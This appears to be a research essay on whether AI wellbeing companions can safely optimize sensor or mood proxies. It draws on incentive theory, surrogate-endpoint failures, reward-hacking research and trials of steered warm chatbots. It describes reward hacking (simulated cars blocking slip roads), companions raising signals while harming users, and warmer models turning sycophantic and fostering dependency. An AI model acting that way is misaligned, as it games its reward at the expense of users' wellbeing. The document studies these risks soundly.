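The companion that maximizes distance increases distance travelled more than twice as much as the one that suggests only walks, but its users feel the same as before. If errands were slightly more unpleasant, its users would feel worse. The companion that suggests only walks ranks last of the four by distance travelled, but it is the only one that improves its users' wellbeing.

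The example doesn't set the correlation between distance and wellbeing among people without a companion. Both might depend mainly on physical health, in which case the correlation could be 0.25 or 0.9 without changing the last column of the table.

The general rule has a simple geometric form. Write g for the list of the actions' effects on the signal, here (1, 2), and f for the list of their effects on wellbeing, here (0.2, −0.1). A companion that spends one unit of effort on maximizing the signal changes wellbeing by

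(f · g) / |g| = |f| cos θ

where f · g multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results, |f| and |g| are their lengths, and θ is the angle between them when we draw them as arrows. If the arrows point the same way, the companion does as much good as it possibly could. At a right angle, as in the example, it does none, and beyond a right angle it does harm from the first unit of effort.

### The same problem in pay

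Economists worked out this mathematics for employees. An employer wants everything a worker contributes but can pay only for what is measured. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) presents a two-task model with the same structure as the example and derives the best bonus rate as f · g / |g|², which is zero for the walks and errands.

Gibbons credits the economist George Baker with clarifying that a good performance measure leads people to take valuable actions, which a strong correlation with what the employer wants does not guarantee. For example, a division's earnings and its firm's share price may correlate mostly because the business cycle moves both, and a manager whose pay depends on earnings will still neglect long-term investment. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) therefore describes each measure by how much it distorts behaviour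 and how much risk it adds. For a companion, factors such as health, jobs and the weather play the same role as the business cycle, and they may account for most of the correlations between movement and mood.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that, leaving risk aside, the square of cos θ is the share of the best possible surplus that the employer can still obtain by paying for the flawed measure. With an angle of 60 degrees, that share is a quarter. Budde adds that this holds only if the tasks are independent and equally costly, because the surplus depends on the behaviour that results from the payment.

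The result changes a good deal if errands use up the user's patience faster, so that the limit is a² + 4b² = 1. A companion that maximizes distance would then put 0.71 into walks and 0.35 into errands. Distance would rise by 1.41 and wellbeing by 0.11, even though each action has the same effects as before. A developer would therefore need to know both how each suggestion affects the user and how readily users accept it.

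Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered tasks that nobody can measure. In one example, a homeowner hires a builder to remodel a house and can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or good advice. If the job is worthless without these unmeasured qualities, and the builder has a fixed amount of attention to divide between them and speed, the best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing early would draw all the builder's attention to speed. The same reasoning supports critics of paying teachers by test scores, who fear that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to focus on what is tested.

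For the imagined companion, asking about the user's quarrel with their sister is this kind of unmeasured work, because no sensor records a reconciliation. Every message about sleep or steps uses attention that the user could have given to the quarrel. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result depends on builders who will do decent work for a flat fee, and a companion fits that assumption if its ordinary training already makes it reasonably helpful. One difference is that a companion doesn't get tired as a builder does, so the scarce resource is the user's time and patience.

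In their model, bonuses become more attractive when effort on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, which might be true of a walk during which the user talks about the sister. Employers can also separate the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another. A developer could likewise reward a bedtime reminder for its effect on sleep while keeping sensor rewards out of the part of the companion that holds conversations. This only works if the reminder can't affect much besides sleep.

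Strong incentives sometimes work as intended. Gibbons cites a firm whose output rose when it began paying workers for each car windscreen they fitted, but he thinks few jobs are as narrow or as easy to monitor. He also lists failures. Sears, for example, paid its car mechanics according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorized, and found that mechanics were misleading customers into unnecessary ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) adds Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Looking back over 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that firms should typically avoid strong financial incentives for their staff. Supporting someone's wellbeing is broader and harder to monitor than most jobs.

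### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Medical researchers face a similar choice whenever the outcome they care about takes years to appear. They often measure something quicker in its place and call it a surrogate endpoint. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic standard for this in 1989, and *Informed decision‐making*, a review of the methods, sets it out. By his definition, a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Prentice stated his main criterion for the rate at which patients reach an outcome over time. In simpler notation it is

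P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment a patient received. In words, once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome. The surrogate also has to predict the outcome, and a treatment that shifts the surrogate has to shift the average outcome.

For a companion, Z is whether somebody uses it, S is the signal and T might be their PHQ-8 score six months later. If the criterion holds, people with the same signal will have the same distribution of PHQ-8 scores whether or not they use the companion. If users have worse scores than non-users with the same signal, the companion has been raising the signal in ways that don't improve wellbeing. The errands in the invented example would produce this pattern.

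*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this test a very high and probably unrealistic standard, because the surrogate must capture all of the treatment's effect. A phone-sensed signal could fail it because a companion may help in ways no phone detects, such as by making a lonely person feel listened to.

Meeting Prentice's criteria doesn't prove that raising the signal will raise wellbeing either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* reports the objection that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. A trial randomizes who gets the companion, but not the level of the signal. Someone who walks 8 km a day because a companion keeps asking probably differs from someone who does it unprompted, and comparing the two can make the companion look better or worse than it is.

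These gaps make possible the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse. A common cause, such as a job, could produce the whole association between the signal and wellbeing, so raising the signal would do nothing to offset the treatment's harms. Or the treatment could have a side effect that outweighs the benefit of a better signal. For example, walking might help a user, but constant reminders to walk might make them anxious.

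The paradox can occur even without side effects if the treatment changes the surrogate most in the people it helps least. Suppose each extra unit of distance lowers wellbeing by 0.1 for half of a companion's users and raises it by 0.3 for the other half. The companion increases distance by 3 units for the first group and 0.5 units for the second.

| | Users harmed by travel | Users helped by travel | Average |
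|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one unit of distance on wellbeing | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Change in distance due to the companion | +3 | +0.5 | +1.75 |
| Change in wellbeing due to the companion | −0.3 | +0.15 | −0.075 |

A companion could increase the distance people travel and still lower their wellbeing on average, even if traveling farther raises wellbeing on average. This could plausibly happen if the people most willing to follow its suggestions also had the most exhausting trips to make.

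### The heart drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

The best-known example of a surrogate failing comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) of the late 1980s. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, which kills within minutes if untreated. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

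*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how CAST tested this by giving patients encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo after a heart attack. The trial enrolled people after a drug had suppressed their extra heartbeats, so the drugs clearly improved the surrogate. But encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to either drug died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on matching placebos (3.5%).

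A smaller trial of another drug, lorcainide, had a similar result, and *Outcome based subgroup analysis* criticizes how the investigators reported it. In the sixth week, 2 of the 24 available patients on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of the 34 on placebo. By then 9 of the 48 people assigned to lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic drug and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

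The arrhythmia figures cover only patients who were alive and still in the study. A developer who averages a wellbeing score over active users makes the same mistake, because the average leaves out anyone who felt worse and deleted the app.

Suggesting a walk is much less dangerous than prescribing a heart drug. But the case for suppressing extra heartbeats was stronger than the case for raising any wellbeing signal today, because there was a known mechanism by which those heartbeats could kill.

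Some surrogates do pass. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied Prentice's criteria and three other methods to natalizumab, a multiple sclerosis drug. It found that relapses in the first year could fully substitute for disability progression over two years as a measure. This required trial data on both relapses and disability. A companion's developer would similarly need a trial that measured both the signal and lasting wellbeing.

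Unlike natalizumab, which stays the same from year to year, a companion that learns is in effect a new treatment after every update. Evidence that a signal works as a surrogate for wellbeing when the companion gives gentle bedtime reminders would not show that it still works when the companion learns to do something else.

### When optimizing a noisy proxy is harmless

An imperfect signal can still be a perfectly good target under some conditions. One is that the noise is unbiased. Suppose that

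signal = c × wellbeing + error

where c is positive and the error has the same average whichever message the companion sends. Then the message with the highest expected signal is also the one with the highest expected wellbeing. This holds even if the correlation is 0.05. Noise makes the companion slow to learn, as in the earlier calculation where it needed decades of data, but doesn't lead it in the wrong direction.

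The condition concerns the signal's average error for each message, which ordinary accuracy tests don't check. Reminding users to charge their phones, as in the earlier example, violates the condition because it changes the error without changing wellbeing. The condition also has to hold for the outcome the companion is meant to improve. A signal might be an unbiased measure of how users feel this evening but a badly biased measure of how satisfied they are with their lives next spring.

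It also helps if the signal lies on the causal path from messages to wellbeing. If messages affect wellbeing only by changing the signal, and a higher signal is good for this user over the whole range in question, then any message that raises the signal helps. Sleep is a plausible candidate, and trials have tested whether improving it improves mood. But the target would have to be actual sleep, which a wristband only estimates. The messages would also need to have no other effect on wellbeing, which is hard to guarantee if the companion comments on the user's bedtime every night.

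Weak pressure offers more limited protection. A companion that nudges somebody from six and a half hours of sleep to seven stays within the range that the developer's volunteers covered, so extremal effects are unlikely. But if the companion encourages something that lowers wellbeing, weak pressure only reduces the harm. When errands lower wellbeing by 0.12, for example, a companion that puts half as much effort into encouraging them still does half the harm.

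Another possible guarantee is a limit on the error. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on much larger risks, distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one known to be small for every policy a system could adopt. Only the second kind of knowledge protects against optimization. Suppose the signal and true wellbeing are on the same scale and differ by at most ε on average under every policy. The policy with the best signal then falls short of the best possible wellbeing by at most 2ε, because the signal can be up to ε too high for the chosen policy and up to ε too low for the best one.

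At current accuracy, this would help very little. The best Berlin model's average error is about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. Even if the error never exceeded 0.6 under any policy, the companion could end up 1.2 points below the best achievable wellbeing, which is probably more than any message could add. The error could also be larger, because 0.6 is an average over ordinary hours in which no companion was trying to raise the estimate.

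### Staying close to a trusted policy

Since nobody can check every possible policy, a developer might keep the companion's policy close to one that already works acceptably. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) analyze what this can guarantee. They start from a base policy, which here could be an ordinary companion that ignores sensor data, and call a signal a proxy if it correlates with the true goal in the situations that arise under that policy. They define reward hacking as when a policy optimized for the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy.

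One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as everybody drives normally. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximize it, the cars blocked the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway sped up, and the drivers behind the blockage never arrived. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a slip road, so the correlation between speed and journey time in normal driving gave no information about what would happen if cars did.

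Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the true improvement. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it is

gain in wellbeing ≥ (1/r) × [gain in signal − √(1 − r²) × D]

where r is the correlation under the base policy and D measures how far the new policy's situations depart from those of the base policy. (D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which grows very quickly when a policy seeks out situations that used to be rare.) If the bracket is positive, wellbeing has improved. If it is negative, the theorem promises nothing, although wellbeing may still have gone up.

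The bracket will rarely be positive when the signal is weak. The gain in signal can never exceed D, by the definition of D, so the bracket is positive only if the companion achieves nearly the largest gain in signal that its departure from the base policy allows.

| Correlation under the base policy | Share of the largest possible signal gain needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 99.2% |
| 0.25 | 96.8% |
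| 0.45 | 89.3% |
| 0.90 | 43.6% |

The first three correlations are the sizes reported earlier for the best Berlin model, distance travelled and Google's wearable model. At a correlation of 0.25, a companion would have to be almost perfectly efficient. It could achieve this by making existing situations slightly more or less common, in exact proportion to their signal. But a companion chooses messages, which influence its user's situations much less precisely.

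Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the idea in simulations, with better results than the theorem alone would suggest. The simulation closest to a health product models people with Type 1 diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Patient health scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The base policy scored −72,600, and optimizing the proxy without limits lowered the score to −599,000. Adding a penalty for departing from the usual situations raised it to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training directly on patient health.

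The penalty's effect depends heavily on what it applies to. Developers of language models usually penalize changes in what the model does at each step. In the diabetes simulator, a policy trained with this kind of penalty scored −74,800, slightly worse than the base policy. A policy could give only slightly less insulin than normal at each step and still take the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalize changes in the states the patient reaches. Similarly, a companion that was slightly more soothing than usual in each message could pass a check on its messages while its user gradually stopped seeing friends.

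A pandemic simulator gave less encouraging results. The best penalty for departing from a trusted policy improved the score from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true goal reached −2.65. The penalty prevented disaster but gave up most of the possible benefit. A companion kept close to a mediocre base policy may likewise remain mediocre.

The method also requires a developer to measure wellbeing. The reported scores use the penalty strength that did best on the true goal, which the researchers could look up because they had built the simulators. The theorem suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation between signal and wellbeing under the base policy, so the developer would have to give questionnaires to people who use the ordinary companion.

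The developer would also have to measure changes in everything that affects wellbeing, but a phone records only some of it. If the phone can't distinguish a walk with a friend from an errand alone, a companion that has replaced every such walk with an errand may seem to have changed very little.

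## Trials that change sleep, activity or phone use and then measure mood

Because randomized trials assign people to interventions by chance, they can show whether changing sleep, movement or phone use affects mood, which correlations alone can't. Treating insomnia reduces depression, exercise programmes probably do too, and people who blocked their phones' internet access for two weeks felt better on average. But these interventions take a lot of effort. A companion would mostly send short messages, and in trials of such messages people walked or slept slightly more without clearly feeling better.

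### Treating insomnia

Cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia (CBT-I) combines strict sleep schedules with techniques for managing worry. *Effectiveness of app-based cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) tested a CBT-I app on 708 people aged 15 to 25 in mainland China and Hong Kong who had insomnia and some depressive symptoms but no current major depression. For six weeks, half received the therapy and half received general health education through a similar app. Over the following year, interviewers who did not know which app each participant had received checked them for major depression by phone.

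In the therapy group, 37 people (10%) developed major depression, compared with 62 (18%) in the control group. Allowing for people who dropped out, the app prevented about one case for every 11 people who received it. This is unusually good evidence because it concerns a diagnosis rather than a mood rating, and the control group also had an app. But two earlier trials of digital CBT-I in adults eased symptoms without preventing diagnosed depression, so the result needs repeating.

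The average difference in symptoms was small. After treatment, the therapy group scored one point lower than the control group on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27. By 12 months the gap had shrunk to half a point and was no longer statistically significant, perhaps partly because people who became depressed left the study and stopped filling in questionnaires.

Total sleep time did not differ between the groups. According to their sleep diaries, people in the therapy group fell asleep faster and slept for more of their time in bed. The app limited each person to a sleep window of at least five hours, based on how long they had been sleeping. A reward based on hours of sleep would not have registered any benefit from this therapy, and it would have given a companion little incentive to tell a tired person to spend less time in bed.

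Improvement in insomnia symptoms statistically accounted for 74% of the therapy's effect on depressive symptoms, even after the researchers removed the sleep item from the depression questionnaire. This is consistent with better sleep relieving the depression, but learning to worry less could have improved both. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in sleep a sensor could detect. Across trials of CBT-I, laboratory sleep recordings have not reliably changed, and movement-sensing wristbands have given mixed results.

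*Improving sleep quality leads to better mental health* (Scott, Webb and colleagues, 2021) pooled 65 trials of interventions that improved sleep, with 8,608 participants. On average, depression scores were 0.63 standard deviations lower in the treated groups. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a random treated person would be less depressed than a random untreated one about 67% of the time.

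*Effectiveness of unguided digital cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia on depressive symptoms* found the same average, 0.63, in 16 trials of programmes people followed without a therapist. This is encouraging for software, but the results varied greatly between trials. In *Emotional Processing Following Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia*, for instance, people with depressive symptoms scored 3.91 points lower than the control group on the PHQ-9 after ten weeks, about four times the difference Chen and colleagues found. *From Better Sleep to Improved Mood*, a 2026 review, describes the effect in recent meta-analyses as small to moderate.

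### Exercise programmes

Exercise has a similar average effect. *A 10 years update of effects of exercise on depression disorders* (2025) combined 11 meta-analyses covering 229 studies and 16,255 participants and found that exercise reduced depressive symptoms by 0.61 standard deviations (95% interval 0.43 to 0.78). Most of the programmes used aerobic exercise.

That is a lot of people, but the comparisons were weaker than in the insomnia trial. Control groups usually received no treatment, a place on a waiting list, or an activity meant to match the attention that the exercisers got. People also know whether they are exercising, and many expect it to improve their mood. *Effects of exercise on depression and anxiety in university students* found an average benefit of 1.10 standard deviations across seven randomized trials in students with mental health difficulties. That is a very large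 effect, but the reviewers rated their certainty as low because the trials had a high risk of bias and the estimate was imprecise.

An exercise programme may include hard effort, company and the satisfaction of getting fitter, but a wristband would record much of this only as steps and a faster heartbeat. It would also count the steps someone takes between hospital wards on a long shift. The exercise trials therefore support helping depressed people to exercise, but they don't show that adding a few hundred steps by any means would improve anyone's mood.

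### Two weeks without mobile internet

*Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 467 iPhone users in the United States and Canada who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a laptop. One group started the block immediately, and the other started after two weeks of normal phone use.

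In the first two weeks, average daily screen time fell from 314 minutes to 161 in the first group and from 336 to 322 in the waiting group. Participants also filled in questionnaires on life satisfaction and on positive and negative feelings, which the team combined into a wellbeing score from 1 to 7. The score rose from 4.65 to 5.05 in the first group and from 4.45 to 4.54 in the waiting group. The first group therefore gained 0.31 points more, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The same calculation for a separate mental health score gives about 0.4 standard deviations. The waiting group improved by similar amounts when it blocked its own internet access.

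The paper reports larger effects, of 0.46 for wellbeing and 0.57 for mental health in the first group. Each figure is the group's average change divided by how much that change varied between people, without subtracting the change in the waiting group. The paper also describes the effect on depressive symptoms as larger than that of antidepressants. I would not put much weight on that comparison, because drug trials subtract the improvement people show on a placebo.

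Only 119 of the 467 participants kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days, and about a third did not finish the surveys. The main analysis included everyone who finished the surveys, whether or not they had complied, so the block may have a larger effect on people who stick to it. But 83% of participants were keen to cut down on phone use before they began, and all of them knew the study was about smartphones and wellbeing, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

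People may not need to give up their smartphones completely to feel better. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which people spent a week either without their smartphones, using them for an hour less each day, or using them as usual. Life satisfaction rose and depression and anxiety fell in both restricted groups. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and more stable among those who had only cut down. Participants reported their own phone use, though, and people are poor at estimating it.

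Phone screen time is an awkward target for an AI companion because its own conversations add to the total. The total can also fall when someone moves their browsing to a laptop without browsing any less. Participants in the internet trial said they consumed less media on all devices, which suggests that most of them did something else with the time.

Participants assigned to block the internet also reported spending more time exercising, in nature and with other people. This is the closest any of these trials came to testing mobility, but it was a limited test because participants reported their own activities and were not assigned to go out. Answering Saeb's 2015 question of whether symptoms would ease if people visited more places would require a trial that assigns people to do so.

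### Randomizing the same person every week

An ordinary trial assigns each person to treatment or control once, while a micro-randomized trial randomly decides whether to send the same person a message each time one could be sent. Researchers can then compare what happens after a message with what happens when none is sent. Because people's circumstances change between assignments, researchers can also learn when messages help.

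*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial with 1,565 interns (doctors in their first year of training) in the United States, run as part of the Intern Health Study. Every week for 26 weeks, software randomly assigned each intern to messages about mood, activity or sleep, or to no messages. In a week with messages, the intern had a 50% chance of receiving one each day. Some gave advice and others summarized the intern's own data. A Fitbit recorded steps and sleep, and the interns rated their mood every evening.

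The software did not optimize anything, so the trial shows the effects of the messages themselves. Activity messages slightly raised step counts, and sleep messages slightly lengthened sleep. Judged by the Fitbit data alone, the messages would have looked successful, but there was some evidence that messages in general slightly lowered mood, and the researchers found no effect on long-term PHQ-9 scores.

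The effects depended on how the previous week had gone. In simplified form, the model for mood was

mood this week = expected mood without messages + Z × (b₀ + b₁ × mood last week)

where Z is 1 in a week with messages and 0 otherwise. The estimate of b₁ was −0.052, so messages did less good the better an intern had been feeling. The same pattern appeared for steps and sleep.

| Outcome | Previous week's daily average | Estimated effect of a week of messages |
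|---|---|---|
| Mood, any messages | 3 | +0.19 |
| Mood, any messages | 9 | −0.12 |
| Steps, activity messages | 5,625 | +165 |
| Steps, activity messages | 12,100 | −60 |
| Sleep, sleep messages | 5 hours | +8 minutes |
| Sleep, sleep messages | 8 hours | −5 minutes |

At the interns' average mood of 7.2, the model predicts a drop of about 0.03. That is too small to notice, but it explains how messages could help interns in a bad week and still do no good overall. The negative effects on steps and sleep are less certain. In a more flexible analysis, they were close to zero for interns who were already walking or sleeping a lot, and the pattern for steps also depended on how the researchers filled in missing data.

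Every intern in the trial received messages in some weeks and none in others, so the weekly comparisons measure short-term effects. They can't show how six months of messages would compare with six months without them, or whether people gradually come to resent the messages, and both questions matter for companions.

### Messages chosen to increase steps

Other trials have used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns to repeat those that increase a reward. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial whose main analysis covered 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. The reward was the number of steps a person's phone counted over the coming day.

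Each morning, the algorithm chose a time of day, a type of feedback ("Yesterday, you walked 3824 steps") and a type of encouragement. It used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible values for how well each option works, draws one value at random from each range, and picks the option with the highest draw. Options that seem to work therefore come up often, but the software still tries options with little data. A second group received messages at random, and a control group received only a weekly question about mood.

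Over the 24 weeks, estimated daily steps rose by 606 (19%) in the group with the algorithm, by 59 (1.6%) in the group with random messages and by 136 (3.9%) in the control group. The algorithm does seem to have increased its reward, but it is less clear how. It skipped the feedback message on 6% of days, versus about 20% in the random group, and the encouragement on 9% of days, versus 24%. Some of the benefit could therefore have come from sending more messages rather than better ones.

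Some of the extra steps may also have been recorded because people carried their phones more often, not because they walked more, since the researchers deliberately gave no instructions about carrying phones. The algorithm's advantage over random messages was clear only among patients recruited from San Francisco clinics. Among people recruited online, the increase in steps did not differ significantly between the three groups.

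Aguilera and colleagues report depression scores only for the start of the trial, so the paper doesn't show whether the people who gained 606 steps became less depressed. This is a pity, because the trial combined a sensed reward, a learning algorithm and participants with depressive symptoms, which is close to what a companion's developer would need to test.

### Messages chosen to improve mood

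A companion could learn from people's own mood ratings instead of sensor estimates. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, tested this approach in StayWell, a 60-day programme of text messages for 1,121 adults. One group received tips chosen by an algorithm to maximize their mood, one received tips at random, and one received no tips. Everyone got a daily text asking them to rate their mood from 1 to 9. In the groups with tips, this text came three hours after the tip.

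Average PHQ-8 scores fell by 3.14 points with the algorithm, 2.50 with random tips and 2.66 with no tips, but the differences between groups were not significant. A developer who tested only the algorithm would have seen depression scores fall by 27% and might well have credited it. Since every group answered questions about mood, the trial can't show whether the questions helped or whether people would have improved anyway. They might have, because people often join such studies when they are feeling particularly bad.

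The result is weak evidence about whether mood is a good target, because the algorithm probably learned very little. It built a separate model for each person, and participants in its group answered about 74% of the mood questions, or roughly 44 each. By the earlier calculation, detecting a small difference between two kinds of message would take about 800 answers. StayWell had six kinds of tip, three times of day and the option of sending nothing. No participant in either group received any one kind of tip more than 18 times, so the algorithm's choices can't have been very far from random. The researchers suggest that pooling data across people might have worked better.

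### Ranking the signals

The table ranks the behaviours by how well these trials support changing them to improve wellbeing. The last column concerns the sensor reading.

| Behaviour | Evidence that changing it helps | Evidence for raising or lowering the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Strongest: many trials, and one large trial with fewer new cases of depression over a year | Weak: therapy helped without lengthening sleep |
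| Exercise | Good: many trials, but often with weak control groups | Weak: prompts added steps without improving mood |
| Phone use | Promising: short trials in which people knew the purpose | Some: screen time halved as wellbeing rose, in people who wanted to cut down |
| Mobility and time at home | Indirect: people with less phone access reported going out more | None from these trials |

Sleep ranks above exercise because the insomnia app prevented diagnosed cases and the control group was better, not because sleep has a larger average effect. Phone use could move up if longer trials with a convincing alternative treatment gave the same result. Distance travelled, the most dependable location signal in comparisons between people, is in the bottom row.

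For most of these behaviours, how much people benefit depends on their starting level. In *Examining fronto-limbic brain and sleep mechanisms of antidepressant effects in cognitive-behavioral therapy*, a study of 48 people without a control group, those who slept for the smallest share of their time in bed before therapy tended to have the largest fall in depression. People who worried more about missing out on what others were doing gained more from blocking mobile internet. In StayWell, by contrast, the algorithm did better than random tips by 1.18 points among people with PHQ-8 scores below 10, but showed no such advantage among those with higher scores. The researchers looked for this difference only after the main result had disappointed them, so it may be due to chance.

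NeCamp and colleagues suggest sending activity messages only to interns who averaged fewer than 10,614 steps a day in the previous week, and sleep messages only to those who slept less than 6.9 hours. If the goal is to improve mood, they suggest stopping messages once an intern's average mood rating reaches 7. These rules can conflict for an intern who walks about 5,600 steps a day and rates their mood at 9. According to two separate analyses from the trial, a week of activity messages would add about 165 steps a day and lower that intern's mood by 0.14. A companion would therefore send the messages if it were rewarded for steps but not if it were rewarded for mood.

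## Trials of chatbots that compare momentary reactions with later wellbeing

StayWell's algorithm could only choose among six kinds of tip, but an AI companion can change everything it writes, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees with its user and which subjects it raises. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that differ in these ways, then asked them how they felt right after a conversation and again days or weeks later. On the whole, the versions people enjoyed more did not leave them better off, and in one trial a flattering chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with the company of other people. Some chatbots did reduce loneliness or improve wellbeing, though often in trials that were short or had weak comparison groups.

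### A month with a warmer or colder model

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence, from two trials with 3,534 adults in the United Kingdom. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session with the model and answered more questions about a month later.

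The researchers varied how hard the model tried to build a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking model joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of its own, and acted as if it cared about the user. The researchers controlled this with a technique called steering. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, and they used about 16,000 examples of warm and cold replies to find a change to those numbers that makes the model warmer. Adding this change while the model writes makes it friendlier, and subtracting it makes it more formal.

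Each participant got one of five steering strengths, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), for the whole trial. The team chose steering over written instructions because, in simulated tests, users could largely override instructions by asking the model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, while the steered model hardly changed when asked. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, with a model that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

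The table gives the average difference between the warm models (positive strengths) and the cold ones (negative strengths) in the four-week trial. The first six rows use 100-point scales.

| Outcome | When participants reported it | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | After every conversation | +7.4 |
| Likeable | After every conversation | +5.4 |
| Helpful | After every conversation | +0.2, not significant |
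| Positive mood | Before and after emotional conversations only | +2.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | Weekly | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | Weekly | +6.0 |
| Emotional health | Before and after the month | 0.00 SD |
| Social health | Before and after the month | +0.04 SD, not significant |

Emotional health combined answers about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and social health covered loneliness and social connection. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Treatments that improved sleep lowered depression scores by 0.63 on average, and even a tenth of that would fall outside this interval. The trial was therefore large enough to show that warmth made very little difference to emotional health, at least over a month and in the general population. It does not show that talking to a chatbot has no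 effect, because the people with cold models also talked to one.

A developer who compared the two kinds of model by mood or engagement would have released a warm one. A one-day test would also have exaggerated the warm models' advantage. In the first session, participants found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings for the warm models fell by 0.17 points per session as the novelty wore off, while ratings for the cold ones rose by 0.19. Mood after talking to a warm model also declined by 0.12 points per session, or about 2.3 points over the month.

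Users rated the warm and cold models about equally helpful every week. If the developer had asked users whether the model helped them rather than whether they enjoyed it, the developer would have had little reason to make it warmer.

Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about 0.5, and the warmest model put some people off. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a strength of 0.28. So even without steering, commercial models were already fairly close to the warmth that people in this trial found most appealing.

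Participants with a warm model probably also got a more agreeable one, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from warmth itself. In tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 36.9% to 88.6% as the strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trials.

### Wanting the model more and liking it less

Participants became more reluctant to give up the model even as it appealed to them less. Each week they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had ended, a measure called separation distress. This rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so distress may not have risen steadily. Over the same month, ratings of how understood participants felt by the model fell by 1.7 points a week.

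People may say they are sad about losing a chatbot because the question prompts them to. Kirk and colleagues therefore also tested behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 against 35.9).

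The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single conversation. If the 44% describes the month-long group, the rate after one conversation was about 28%, so much of the behaviour may be ordinary politeness. Warm and cold models did not differ significantly overall, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. About 16% of those who did so felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the others. Staying to say goodbye to that model therefore seems to have been less pleasant, even though it looks like affection. A companion that counted extra minutes of conversation as a sign of wellbeing would miss this difference.

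The researchers also looked for people who wanted the model more over time while liking it less, a pattern seen in addiction. For each participant, they estimated a trend in liking from daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and a trend in wanting from separation distress. Both trends rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more while wanting it less. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a dependency profile.

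Using a warm model instead of a cold one made this profile about four percentage points more common, or one extra person for every 23 who used a warm model. Warm models that discussed emotional topics are the closest to a commercial companion, and compared with cold models that discussed politics, they led to one extra person with this profile for every 11 users.

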